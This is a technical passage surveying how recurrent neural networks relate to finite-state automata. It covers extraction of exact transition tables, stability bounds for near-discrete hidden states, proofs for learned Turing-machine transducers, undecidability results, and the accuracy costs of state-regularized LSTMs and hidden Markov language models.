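For binary arithmetic, the researchers trained networks with one, two or three times as many states as the expert, each on three sizes of training set. They trained another nine networks to imitate a universal expert, which reads a Turing machine's description and input from the grid and carries out the machine's steps. (A Turing machine is a finite controller that works on an unbounded tape.) Three movable bookmarks let the expert jump between the description and the tape. The researchers ran all the length tests in this table before annealing.

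| Task | Training traces | Longest training input | Tested length | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 to 75 | 3 digits per number | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 to 300 | 5 digits per number | 1,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Simulating Turing machines | 75 to 225 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols | 2 of 9 |

To pass, an arithmetic network had to predict every write and move correctly on ten random pairs of numbers and on all four pairs made of repeated digits, such as 111… + 111…. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps, and the networks were trained only on sums of numbers with at most three digits. Fourteen pairs are a tiny sample of the possible inputs, but a single wrong write or move in tens of millions of steps would have meant failure.

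The universal networks were tested on ten tasks, including five programs not seen in training, such as reversing or copying a string. The longest test trace had more than 15 million steps. Several of the seven networks that did not pass every task solved all eight programs of fixed size and failed only when the simulated Turing machine was larger.

The relaxed automaton is probably not the reason for this generalization, because an ordinary simple recurrent network and a GRU, trained on recorded actions for the two binary tasks, also passed at 5,000 and 1,000 digits. The researchers attribute the generalization to the combination of a network that can track states, an unbounded grid and recorded actions. The softmax form makes the result readable, and after the penalty its table is close to deterministic. It also makes training harder, and the softmax networks could not fit even small training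 sets for decimal arithmetic.

A network that can represent an automaton does not reliably learn one. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) tested state-space models, which also update a continuous hidden state by matrix multiplication, on 20 benchmarks from a competition in the synthesis of control programs. Moore machines, whose outputs depend on the current state, can be written exactly into the weights of such a model. Gradient descent nevertheless produced perfect emulation in only 33.3% of cases and performed much worse than standard automata-learning algorithms. The paper's solution is to learn the automaton by other means, write it into the weights and continue training from there. The tasks and training data differed from the transducer's, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of the softmax columns.

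### What the relaxed automaton gives up

**The number of states** has to be guessed before training, and the guess has to be well above the true number. Umili and Capobianco varied the number of available states from 10 to 120 for a random 20-state target over three symbols, and the best results needed 70 or more, about 3.5 times the true number. Similarly, all ten transducer successes on the binary tasks came from networks with two or three times the expert's number of states, and none of the six networks with exactly the expert's number succeeded. For a new language the true number is unknown, but in both studies a large surplus did little harm on most targets because minimization removed most of the extra states. One can therefore start large and check whether the minimized automaton stays the same size when the network grows.

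The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of states, because every state has a score for every possible successor, once per symbol. With three symbols, DeepDFA has 30,200 parameters for 100 states and 120,400 for 200. This is fewer than in the LSTMs and GRUs it was compared with on the same targets, but the growth matters for languages that need many states. With two symbols, a network of ten thresholded units has up to 1,024 hidden states and only about 200 weights, while a relaxed automaton with 1,024 states has about two million. The relaxed automaton can represent any transition table on those states, but the thresholded network can represent only some of them.

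**The inputs** must be symbols from a fixed list, since each symbol has its own matrix. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and 100 states would take 500 million transition scores. Images or sensor readings have no symbols at all until something assigns them. DeepDFA has an extension for this case, in which the input at each step is a list of probabilities over the symbols and the network averages the matrices with those weights:

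```
h_t = Σ_x P(x at step t) · h_{t-1} · T[x]
```

The extended network tolerated random noise in the inputs better than the SAT-based learner, which needed each input rounded to the nearest symbol first. But uncertain inputs make the hidden state uncertain even if the table is exact. If a parity automaton in state "even" reads an input that is a 0 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, its hidden state becomes (0.7, 0.3). After ten such inputs it is almost exactly (0.5, 0.5), so it no longer indicates which state the automaton is in, although the table is still a readable DFA.

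A separate network can supply the probabilities. In *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), it assigns each raw observation a probability for every symbol, and a probabilistic Moore machine processes the result. The work concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial from rewards, and the machine tracks the agent's progress on a task. Umili and Capobianco continued this line in 2026 with DeepDFA as the machine. They supplied the automaton in advance, so the network only had to learn which observations correspond to which symbols. When rewards were frequent, their agents did almost as well as agents given the correct symbols. When rewards were sparse, they did much worse than those agents and only slightly better than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, because an agent acting randomly seldom completed the task and so got little feedback about its symbols.

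## When the extracted automaton is exactly the network

If a network's hidden state can take only a few values, a short search finds an automaton that matches the network exactly, without any test strings. If the hidden states only come close to a few points, whether the match is exact depends on whether small errors shrink or build up as the network runs.

### Enumerating the hidden states

For a memory-less network with thresholds or one-hot hidden states, the search is as follows:

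```
states = [h_0]
for s in states:                    (the list grows during the loop)
    accepting[s] = output_layer(s)
    for x in alphabet:
        t = f(s, x)
        next[s, x] = t
        if t is not in states: add t to states
minimize the automaton
```

The search applies every symbol to the initial hidden state, adds each new vector to the list, and repeats this for the new vectors. It stops when no symbol leads from a listed vector to an unlisted one. The list is then closed under the update, as exact extraction requires.

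Extracting the automaton requires running the network's update once for each reachable hidden state and input symbol. The thresholded network that Zeng and colleagues trained on Tomita 4 reached six hidden states, so with two input symbols, twelve evaluations give its whole transition table. For a network with a hundred two-valued units, the number of reachable hidden states is unknown until the search ends.

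*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to recurrent networks in general. Every hidden vector the network reaches becomes a state, and two states merge if, for each symbol, the network sends both to the same vector. Without discretization, this merging is not guaranteed to leave a small set of states.

Counting observed transitions is less reliable. Suppose a thresholded network has learned the language of strings that never contain ten 1s in a row. The smallest DFA has 11 states, so if the network uses one hidden state for each, 22 evaluations are enough, one for each state and symbol. But a random string of 20 symbols contains a run of ten 1s 0.6% of the time, and a sample of 100 such strings contains no run more than half the time. Counting would then miss the transition into the dead state, which is the only transition that distinguishes the language from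 the set of all strings.

### Why a nearly discrete table can fail

Take the relaxed parity automaton again, now with 0.99 on the right transition and 0.01 on the wrong one. If the weight on the correct state is w, one more symbol changes it to 0.99w + 0.01(1 − w). Starting from 1, the weight after n symbols is

```
(1 + 0.98^n) / 2
```

which is 0.57 after 100 symbols and practically 0.5 after 1,000. As before, it never falls below 0.5, so the answers stay correct in exact arithmetic.

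Small errors can matter more in other languages. In the automaton for "no 000", suppose that each of the three accepting states sends 0.01 of its weight to the dead state at every symbol, and that the dead state keeps all its weight. The accepting states then hold 0.99^n of the weight after n symbols. This falls below one half at the 69th symbol, so the network rejects every string of 69 or more symbols, even though every intended transition has a probability of at least 0.99.

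The leakage builds up because the update is linear. Suppose that reading a certain sequence of symbols always returns the automaton to the state it started in, as "11" does for parity. Let F(h) = Ah + b be the combined effect of that sequence on the hidden state, and let c_1 and c_2 be the points that represent two automaton states. If F returns each point to itself, then subtracting the two equations gives

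```
A(c_1 − c_2) = c_1 − c_2
```

An error that moves the hidden state from c_1 part of the way towards c_2 therefore stays the same throughout the sequence. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of argument to networks that represent one automaton state by several hidden vectors. The argument still holds if the averages of these groups of vectors stay fixed and differ from one another.

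A linear update can correct errors only where the automaton merges states. In the "no 000" language, reading a 1 sends all three accepting states to the same successor, which removes any leakage among them. Parity never merges its two states, so an exact linear network for parity needs a table of exact 0s and 1s.

### When small clouds behave like points

A nonlinear network can tolerate small errors if its update shrinks them. Suppose that each automaton state q has a centre c_q in hidden-state space, and that two conditions hold for every symbol x:

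- Within a distance r of each centre, the update shrinks distances by a factor L below 1, so |f(h, x) − f(h′, x)| ≤ L·|h − h′|.
- From each centre, the update lands within a distance e of the next centre, so |f(c_q, x) − c_next| ≤ e.

For a hidden state h within r of c_q, these conditions give

```
|f(h, x) − c_next| ≤ |f(h, x) − f(c_q, x)| + |f(c_q, x) − c_next|
                   ≤ L·r + e
```

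The result is at most r if r is at least e/(1 − L). So if the first condition holds out to radius e/(1 − L), balls of that radius around the centres map into one another, and a network that starts inside the start state's ball stays in the correct ball for strings of any length.

The output layer must also give the same answer throughout each ball. If it accepts when a score is positive, and the score changes by at most M per unit of distance, then the score at each centre must be more than M·r from zero. If the computer's rounding moves the hidden state by up to ρ at each step, e + ρ replaces e in the formula.

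The update h ← σ(10h − 5), which should keep a unit at 0 or 1, meets these conditions. It maps 1 to 0.9933, so e is 0.0067. Its slope near 0 and 1 is about 0.07, so the radius is 0.0072, and the unit stays within that distance of the correct value indefinitely.

The update h ← σ(3h − 1.5) shrinks distances everywhere, since its slope is at most 0.75, but it moves each of the centres, 0 and 1, by 0.18. The radius is then 0.73, so the balls around 0 and 1 overlap and no output layer can separate them. The two values drifted together under this update in the earlier discussion of thresholds. The network in Kolen's example breaks the first condition instead, because it moves nearby starting points apart.

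In *Constructing deterministic finite-state automata in recurrent neural networks*, Omlin and Giles build a network from any given DFA by setting every weight and bias to H, −H, −H/2 or 0 for a single number H. The unit σ(10h − 5) follows this pattern with H = 10. A lone unit needs H above 4 to keep two values apart, because its slope at the midpoint is H/4 and must exceed 1.

In a larger network, the small signals from inactive units add up. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles therefore relate the required weight strength to network size, and prove that the network and the DFA accept the same language. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) gives a related construction with n + 1 units for a DFA with n states. These proofs show that stable networks exist, but training may not find them.

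As a partial converse, Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network that robustly carries out a DFA's computation must divide its hidden-state space into separate closed regions, each with some volume. He also concluded that networks with noise in their hidden state can perform only finite-state computations, and later published a correction to that proof. Maass and Orponen found in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces analog computation to the power of finite automata. Neither result guarantees that the automaton is small enough to read.

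### Applying the condition to trained networks

State-regularized networks become exact automata as the temperature τ goes to zero, but Wang and Niepert ran theirs at τ = 1 and averaged the centroids. The contraction condition can cover this case. Let the leakage η be the total weight on centroids other than the intended one, and let D be the largest distance between any two centroids. With dot-product weights, the averaged state is within ηD of the intended centroid, and the slope of the averaging step is at most ηD²/τ. If the GRU update stretches distances by at most a factor K, then L is at most KηD²/τ.

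For example, the two centroids with entries of 0.25 and −0.25 in the earlier 100-unit network are 5 apart, and a candidate that equals one of them leaks 0.0000037 to the other at temperature 1. The miss is then at most 0.00002. The GRU's update would have to stretch distances more than 10,000-fold before L reached 1, so such a network is safely an automaton at temperature 1.

Wang and Niepert did not calculate such a bound for their trained networks. Their evidence at temperature 1 consists of the recovered DFAs and plotted weights for the two-symbol string 10 in Tomita 1. The five extracted DFAs probably describe their networks exactly, but nobody has proved it. The leakage was much larger in the LSTM trained on balanced brackets, where it averaged 0.17, so the hidden state could be 17% of D away from the top centroid.

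Noise-trained networks suit this analysis because most of their active units are saturated. Suppose each active unit has a weighted sum of at least 4 in absolute value at every centre, and the absolute values of its recurrent weights add up to 12. If every hidden value is wrong by up to 0.2, the weighted sum changes by at most 2.4. It is still at least 1.6 in absolute value, and tanh(1.6) is 0.92, so the error shrinks to at most 0.08. After one more symbol, it is at most 0.005. This shrinkage guarantees correct transitions for strings of any length.

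Idle units stay near 0, where tanh has a slope of about 1, so they shrink errors only if the absolute values of their incoming recurrent weights add up to less than 1. The L1 penalty helps meet this condition, and *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* reports that only weights involving the active units differed significantly from zero.

The paper's perturbation tests are consistent with this, but they covered only a sample of random disturbances. Calculating the bound above would prove the observed stability, and it requires only the trained weights and cluster centres.

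### Proofs for the learned transducers

Papazov and colleagues went furthest in proving that extracted machines are correct. They separated the claim that the extracted machine does exactly what the expert does from the claim that the neural network does exactly what the extracted machine does.

For the sharpened softmax transducers, extraction takes the largest entry in each column. The researchers also trained transducers whose matrices can hold any numbers, and for these they developed metric extraction:

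1. Run the trained network on many inputs and let its own writes and moves determine what it reads next. Record every hidden state, symbol, action and next hidden state.
2. Link any two hidden states closer together than a chosen distance. Each connected group becomes one state of the machine, even if a chain of links makes the group wider than that distance.
3. If the same group and symbol lead to different actions, the distance is too large. Halve it and start again.
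4. If the same group and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups and check for conflicts again.
5. Stop when each group and symbol lead to a single action and a single next group, and then merge equivalent states.

The resulting machine reproduces every recorded run, but unlike an enumerated table it has no transition for a combination that never occurred.

The researchers then proved that eight extracted machines match their experts on all valid inputs of any length. The table lists the machines and the size of the finite part of each proof. The last column gives the run after which metric extraction stopped changing the machine.

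| Task | Extraction | States | Finite checks in the proof | Last change to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | metric | 22 | 50 | run 4 of 100 |
| Binary multiplication | metric | 61 | 130 | run 42 of 100 |
| Decimal addition | metric | 52 | 266 | run 143 of 250 |
| Decimal multiplication | metric | 182 | 1,509 | run 1,870 of 2,000 |
| Simulating Turing machines | metric | 44 | 160 | run 23 of 100 |
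| Binary addition | largest entries | 17 | 52 | |
| Binary multiplication | largest entries | 52 | 201 | |
| Simulating Turing machines | largest entries | 28 | 162 | |

Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as scanning for the plus sign or carrying a digit. It lists which states of the extracted machine can occur in each phase and checks every symbol the machine could read there. For example, when the addition expert is carrying a 1 and reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. In state 18, the metric machine does the same and stays in state 18. If every check succeeds, two machines that start at the same position on the same grid will always write the same symbols and make the same moves.

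The finite checks help only if the phases cover every valid input. Showing that they do requires an invariant, a statement that remains true after every round. In binary addition, the invariant is that once the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the grid holds the first number plus the value of those k digits. Induction on k then covers numbers of any length.

The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked the arguments by reading them. Their programs also verify the finite transition checks, but only that reading supports the invariants, which extend the result to unlimited lengths.

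### From the extracted machine to the network

These proofs are about the extracted machines. They extend to the networks only under an additional assumption, which the researchers supported with experiments but did not prove.

For metric extraction, the researchers assume that no further run would ever change the machine. It follows almost immediately that the machine matches the network exactly, because any input on which the two differed would change the machine. Their evidence for the assumption is that the machine stopped changing while they were still adding runs. This is reasonably convincing for binary addition, where the machine settled after 4 of 100 runs, but much weaker for decimal multiplication, where the last change came at run 1,870 of 2,000. They also chose 1,645 of those 2,000 inputs to cover the cases of the algorithm, which would be difficult if nobody knew the algorithm.

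For softmax transducers, they assume that leakage stays bounded. They measure it by adding up the absolute differences between the hidden state and the one-hot vector of the intended state. A hidden state of (0.9, 0.1) that should be (1, 0) has a leakage of 0.2. Suppose this is at most ε at every step of every valid input. Let μ be the smallest lead that a correct action has over any competing action when the hidden state is exactly one-hot, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in an action's score. The network always takes the same actions as the extracted machine if

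```
μ > ε + 2ρ
```

Because the scores in the table lie between 0 and 1, leakage of ε can reduce the lead by at most ε. If the first state in the example always writes a 1 and the second always writes a 0, the lead is 1 with a one-hot hidden state and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the leaky one. Rounding can lower the correct score by ρ and raise a competitor's by ρ, so it can reduce the lead by up to 2ρ. If the two machines take the same action, they read the same next symbol, so by induction they agree at every step.

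However, ε must hold for executions of any length. After the sharpening stage, the largest entry in every column of the two arithmetic networks was above 1 − 0.00000012, but the longest addition test took about 50 million steps. If each step leaked 0.00000012 of the weight and none returned, more than 99% would have leaked by the end.

Some of the weight returns, because different states often have the same successor. In the minimized adder, eight of the 17 states go to the same state on reading a 0. The true leakage may therefore be tiny, but sharp columns alone do not prove it. The long tests did not measure the leakage after sharpening, because they used the unsharpened networks. Longer sharpening reduced the unwanted probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer can store, which would make the leakage negligible in any feasible run. Exact 0s and 1s, with arithmetic that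 preserves them, would satisfy the assumption with ε = ρ = 0.

### The cell state of an LSTM

A table built from an LSTM's hidden state alone is incomplete, because two strings can lead to the same hidden state but different cell states, so the same later symbol can produce different outputs.

The gap can be large for state-regularized LSTMs trained on balanced brackets. Wang and Niepert trained them on brackets nested up to five deep, using five centroids and extra connections that let the gates read the cell state. With the larger of two training sets, they had an error rate of 2% on strings nested 20 deep and up to 1,000 symbols long, compared with 54% for an ordinary LSTM.

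No automaton with five states could match this. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* uses to characterize regular languages, the smallest DFA needs separate states for two strings whenever adding the same ending to both puts only one of them in the language. For instance, adding 7 closing brackets balances a string of 7 opening brackets but not a string of 8. Tracking up to 20 open brackets therefore takes at least 21 states. Wang and Niepert designed the method to move memory from the hidden state into the cell state, so when the network performs well on such languages, its table is no longer readable.

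Enumeration still works in principle if each state is a pair of a hidden state and a cell state. But if the cell state acts as a counter, each new count adds a pair, and the search continues until the counter reaches the limit of the number format.

### Comparing networks with automata in general

Once enumeration has turned a discretized network into a DFA, comparing it with a known automaton is easy. If two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols, and a short calculation finds such a string.

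No method can decide, for every recurrent network, whether an extracted automaton matches it exactly. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks assign the same weight to every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that the problem remains undecidable when one of the networks is replaced by a probabilistic automaton with a single state.

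Their automaton stops with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise writes the letter "a", so it gives the string of n copies of "a" a probability of 1/2^(n+1). They build a network that simulates a Turing machine while it reads, with one hidden unit that stays at 0 until the machine halts. While that unit is 0, the network also gives stopping a probability of 1/2. The network and the automaton therefore agree on every string exactly when the Turing machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. No algorithm can calculate a distance between such networks and automata either, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

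These proofs use networks with ReLU units that store numbers to unlimited precision. As Bergsträßer and colleagues point out, a network with a fixed number of bits is always a finite automaton, so the comparison becomes decidable. It can still be impractical. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a given amount on some string up to a given length, even when the network uses only two bits per hidden unit. This means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

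Testing also can't always show that two small finite controllers are equivalent if they work on an unbounded grid. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. They also built a 14-state machine for binary addition that reproduces every action of the expert on numbers of up to three digits, the longest used in training, but stops too early on some longer numbers.

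## What discreteness costs in accuracy, training and scale

A network whose only memory is a hidden state with k possible values can carry at most log2 k bits from one symbol to the next, which is 3.3 bits for 10 states, 5.6 for 50 and 10.0 for 1,000. Better training cannot raise this limit. The network treats two strings that lead to the same state identically from then on, so it can distinguish at most k groups of strings.

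If a DFA with n states recognizes the language, a limit of k states does not reduce accuracy once k reaches n. Balanced brackets nested up to depth D need D + 2 states: one for each possible number of open brackets, from 0 to D, and a dead state for strings that can no longer be correct. Depth 20 takes 22 states, or 4.5 bits, and depth 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. If the language has both round and square brackets, the state has to record the kind of every open bracket in order, not just the number, and depth 20 takes 2^21 states, about two million.

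Wang and Niepert tested recall of such a list. The network reads ten symbols, each drawn from a set of eight, then 100 or 500 blanks, then a signal to repeat the ten symbols in order. There are 8^10 possible lists, so perfect recall takes 30 bits. A network whose only memory is 20 discrete states holds 4.3 bits, which can lower the loss on this task by at most 14% compared with guessing. Their state-regularized LSTMs had at most 20 centroids, yet with 500 blanks they still beat the guessing baseline, which an ordinary LSTM struggled to do. They have room for the list in the cell state, which consists of 128 or 256 unbounded numbers.

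Thresholded networks can store more, 100 bits with a hundred two-valued units, but a readable table can use only a small part of that. A table of a few hundred states is already a lot to read, and it takes only eight or nine bits to encode which state the network is in. The accuracy lost by keeping a network readable therefore depends on how much of the past the task requires it to remember, and a Tomita language requires far less than English text.

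### Regular languages

No Tomita language needs more than five states, so the limit does no harm there, and a discrete hidden state may even improve accuracy because it prevents drift. Das and Mozer tested this in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* with five versions of one second-order network:

- no clustering at all;
- rigid quantization during training, comparable to the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues;
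- ordinary training, with Forgy's algorithm quantizing the hidden states afterwards;
- DOLCE with Forgy's algorithm;
- DOLCE with the Gaussian mixture.

The small training sets had 50 to 150 strings of at most 5 to 10 symbols, depending on the language. For each language and version, they trained ten networks from different starting weights and tested them on 3,000 new strings, half of them in the language. Both forms of DOLCE, which let the clusters harden gradually, made fewer errors on the new strings than the other three versions, including those that quantized rigidly during or after training. The Gaussian mixture consistently beat Forgy's algorithm.

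These averages exclude runs that failed to converge, which Das and Mozer replaced without reporting how many there were. A version that converged once in ten attempts would therefore look as good as one that converged nine times in ten. They also tuned the learning settings of each version to its training sets. The comparison is good evidence about networks that have learned their training data, but not about how many attempts each method takes to get that far.

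### Reviews, digits and Wikipedia articles

Nobody knows how many states a film review or a handwritten digit requires, so tasks like these are a harder test. Wang and Niepert ran state-regularized LSTMs on three of them:

- **IMDB.** The network reads a film review, 285 words long on average in the training set, and decides whether it is positive or negative. There are 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing.
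- **Sequential MNIST.** The network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and names the digit.
- **Wikipedia.** The network predicts each next word in a collection of 7,500 articles, with 22.5 million words for training and a vocabulary of 77,000. The score is perplexity. A perplexity of 85 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 85 equally likely words.

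Some of the LSTMs had peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state. The regularized networks used 10 centroids for IMDB, 100 for MNIST and 1,000 for Wikipedia.

| Measure | LSTM | Regularized LSTM | LSTM with peepholes | Regularized LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB test error | 10.1% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| Sequential MNIST accuracy | 97.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
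| Wikipedia test perplexity | 85.2 | 82.7 | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Seconds per training epoch | 400 | 429 | 410 | 466 |

The regularized network did better than the ordinary one in all six pairs. On reviews cut to ten words, regularization increased the time per epoch by 7% without peepholes and 14% with them. The regularized network sometimes converged in fewer epochs than the ordinary one and sometimes in more. The thresholded networks of 1993 needed 30% more epochs than analog ones.

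The gains are small, and some are no larger than the effect of changing the number of centroids. With peepholes, going from 10 to 50 centroids raised the IMDB error from 9.2% to 9.8%. Going from 100 to 50 on MNIST lowered the accuracy from 99.2% to 98.6%, almost the level of the ordinary network. Each score is a single figure, with no spread given over repeated runs. On Wikipedia, the improvement is 0.04 bits per word without peepholes and 0.10 with them, which Wang and Niepert call modest. Networks that could look back at earlier hidden states reached a perplexity of 75.8 on the same data.

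Much of the improvement probably comes from reduced overfitting. None of the networks tested used dropout, the standard method of switching off random units during training to limit memorization. On IMDB, the test error of the ordinary LSTM rose again as training continued, while that of the regularized networks did not. Pulling the hidden state towards a few centroids limits what the network can memorize, as dropout would, so the gap might be smaller against a well-regularized LSTM.

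The regularized LSTM's advantage was larger when test reviews were much longer than training reviews. After training on only ten words per review, the ordinary LSTM with peepholes had a test error of 28.0% on 100-word reviews and 30.1% on 200-word reviews, while the regularized version had 26.0% and 26.2%.

### The same networks without their escape routes

None of these scores measures how much accuracy a network loses when it is made extractable. The guarantee that a state-regularized network becomes a DFA at low temperature applies only to memory-less networks, and every network in the table has a cell state. The networks could use it to store information that the centroids couldn't hold and that no transition table would record. On MNIST, the classifier even read the final cell state directly.

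Networks could also get around the limit by averaging centroids. At temperature 1, the hidden state is a weighted average of the k centroids, which takes up to k − 1 real numbers to describe. A network with ten centroids can therefore hold more than 3.3 bits in its hidden state as long as the weights stay spread over several centroids.

Wang and colleagues blocked each of these routes separately. In two versions of the network with peepholes, they replaced the plain average with a near-discrete alternative, either the highest-weight centroid or the Gumbel-softmax. Two other networks, a GRU and a simple recurrent network, kept the average but had no cell state.

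| Network | Cell state | Hidden state | IMDB test error | Sequential MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with peepholes | yes | unrestricted | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Regularized | yes | average of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Regularized | yes | highest-weight centroid | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Regularized | yes | Gumbel-softmax | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Regularized GRU | no | average of centroids | 13.6% | did not converge |
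| Regularized simple network | no | average of centroids | 31.9% | did not converge |

(The paper does not name the dataset for the figures of 13.6% and 31.9%, but the context points to IMDB.)

With a nearly discrete hidden state, the network did worse than the unregularized LSTM on both tasks, even though it kept its cell state. Its MNIST error was about three times the LSTM's in one version and more than four times in the other. Some of this gap may come from difficulty in training rather than limited capacity, because near-discrete choices give poor gradients. A different temperature schedule might have helped.

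The two networks without a cell state did worst, and they are the only ones in the table that the theorem covers. A network that reads a digit pixel by pixel has to remember roughly where the ink was in the rows above. A single row of 28 black or white pixels can take 2^28 forms, while a hundred centroids can store only about 6.6 bits, enough for a crude summary. But Wang and colleagues report no ordinary GRU or simple network for comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much of the poor performance is due to the centroids and how much to the missing cell state. The simple network in particular may have been a poor choice for long reviews, even with an ordinary hidden state.

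A text-classification experiment points the same way but is even harder to interpret. A regularized LSTM assigned 85.6% of messages from 20 internet newsgroups to the right group. A regularized simple network with 20 centroids reached 65.7%, but on data without headers and footnotes, which often reveal the group.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method makes networks more interpretable "without sacrificing accuracy", which is fair for networks with a cell state and averaged centroids. The conclusion does not extend to a network that could be replaced by its transition table, because such a network would have neither feature and they did not test that combination on these tasks.

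### Ordinary and softmax transducers

Papazov and colleagues come closer to a paired test, because their ordinary and softmax transducers use the same update rule and differ only in whether the matrices can hold any numbers or only probabilities. The table shows how many training runs in each sweep passed the longest tests, which were the same for both transducers.

| Task | Ordinary transducer | Softmax transducer |
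|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulating Turing machines | 3 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 5 of 9 | could not fit the training data |
| Decimal multiplication | 2 of 9 | could not fit the training data |

The counts are not directly comparable as success rates. The ordinary runs lasted between 250,000 and 4 million updates and differed mainly in training length and schedule. The softmax runs each lasted 100,000 updates and differed in the number of states and training traces. Still, the ordinary transducer learned decimal addition from 250 traces, while the softmax version failed to fit even very small decimal training sets.

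This failure comes from the optimization, not from a lack of capacity. Papazov and colleagues prove that a softmax transducer with d + 1 hidden units can reproduce any controller with d states in exact arithmetic, and that d units are enough on a computer that rounds tiny probabilities to zero. The expert for decimal addition has only 19 states. The researchers report that the softmax columns quickly saturated, the gradients vanished and learning stalled.

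The softmax can make the gradient vanish in two ways, and training has little room between them. If each transition column spreads its probability over many states, the network soon loses information about earlier symbols. At the published starting values, each column of a 19-state network gives a probability of 0.13 to staying in the same state and 0.05 to each of the others. Reading one symbol then shrinks any difference between two hidden states to 8% of its size, and after three symbols less than a thousandth is left. The gradient shrinks at the same rate as it passes back through these matrices, so the network gets almost no signal about what it should have remembered ten steps earlier. If each column puts nearly all its probability on one state, the network keeps the information but hardly learns, because the softmax passes back almost no gradient, as in DeepDFA at low temperatures.

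The ordinary transducer avoids both problems at the start of training because its transition matrices are initialized as identity matrices, which preserve every difference, and its entries do not saturate.

This arithmetic explains why the softmax version is harder to train, but not why it failed on the decimal tasks, since the binary networks started in the same way and succeeded. The size of the transition table is probably part of the reason. With as many states as the expert, the table has 228 columns for decimal addition and 1,296 for decimal multiplication, compared with 44 and 128 for the binary tasks. But a softmax network with 270 columns learned to simulate Turing machines, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. Papazov and colleagues leave a reliable training procedure for larger softmax transducers to future work, and a better procedure might close the gap.

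The softmax version also needed a larger hidden state. On binary addition, the ordinary transducer passed the longest tests with as few as 8 hidden units, although the expert has 11 states. This is possible because a vector of arbitrary numbers can represent more states than it has entries. The softmax transducers that passed had at least 22 units, which takes 2,750 parameters, compared with 891 for an 11-unit ordinary transducer. For simulating Turing machines, the softmax transducer had 12,720 parameters and the ordinary one had 4,335.

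In return, the softmax networks were more consistent. All nine ordinary transducers in the binary-addition sweep handled random 5,000-digit numbers, but four failed on numbers made of one repeated digit. Each softmax network handled random and repeated-digit numbers up to the same length. This fits the idea that a network close to a discrete table either has the right rule or does not, whereas an ordinary network can follow the rule on typical inputs but fail on unusual ones.

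Once a softmax transducer had learned its task, sharpening its table until it was almost exactly discrete took only a twentieth as many updates as the training before it. No softmax network had learned decimal arithmetic, so for that task the researchers had to use metric extraction on the ordinary transducer.

### Finite-state language models

Language modelling has a longer history of models with a fixed set of states. A hidden Markov model moves among k hidden states with fixed transition probabilities and emits one word from each state it visits. Because only the words are visible, the model predicts the next word by keeping a probability for each state it might be in, much as a relaxed automaton does, and updates these probabilities after each word.

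Small hidden Markov models are much worse at language modeling than LSTMs. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (Chiu and Rush, 2020) cites a 900-state model that Buys, Bisk and Choi trained in 2018. Its perplexity on the validation set of the Penn Treebank, which has about 930,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000, was 284.6, compared with 93.6 for an LSTM with two layers of 256 units. Buys, Bisk and Choi also tried a hybrid with a recurrent network, which reached 142.3 but gave up the assumptions that define a hidden Markov model.

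Chiu and Rush therefore built a model with 2^15 = 32,768 states. Such a model has about a billion possible transitions, so they needed several devices to make training feasible:

1. They divided the states into 128 groups of 256 and allowed each word to come from only one group. After reading a word, the model has to consider only the 256 states of that word's group, and a step involves about 65,000 transitions instead of a billion.
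2. A small neural network generates the transition and emission tables from one learned vector per state and per word. In a model with 2^14 states, this reduced the number of parameters from 423 million to 7.2 million. It also improved validation perplexity from 169 to 134.
3. In every training batch they switched off a random half of the states. Without this, the 2^14-state model fitted the training text better but had a validation perplexity of 157 instead of 134.

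The second device is relevant to relaxed automata, whose transition tables also grow with the square of the number of states. The table below gives test perplexities for the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which has two million training words and a vocabulary of 33,000.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences, smoothed | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Feedforward network, five-word sequences | 152.0 | 195.0 |
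| Hidden Markov model, 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| LSTM, two layers of 256 units | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| AWD-LSTM, a larger and heavily regularized LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |

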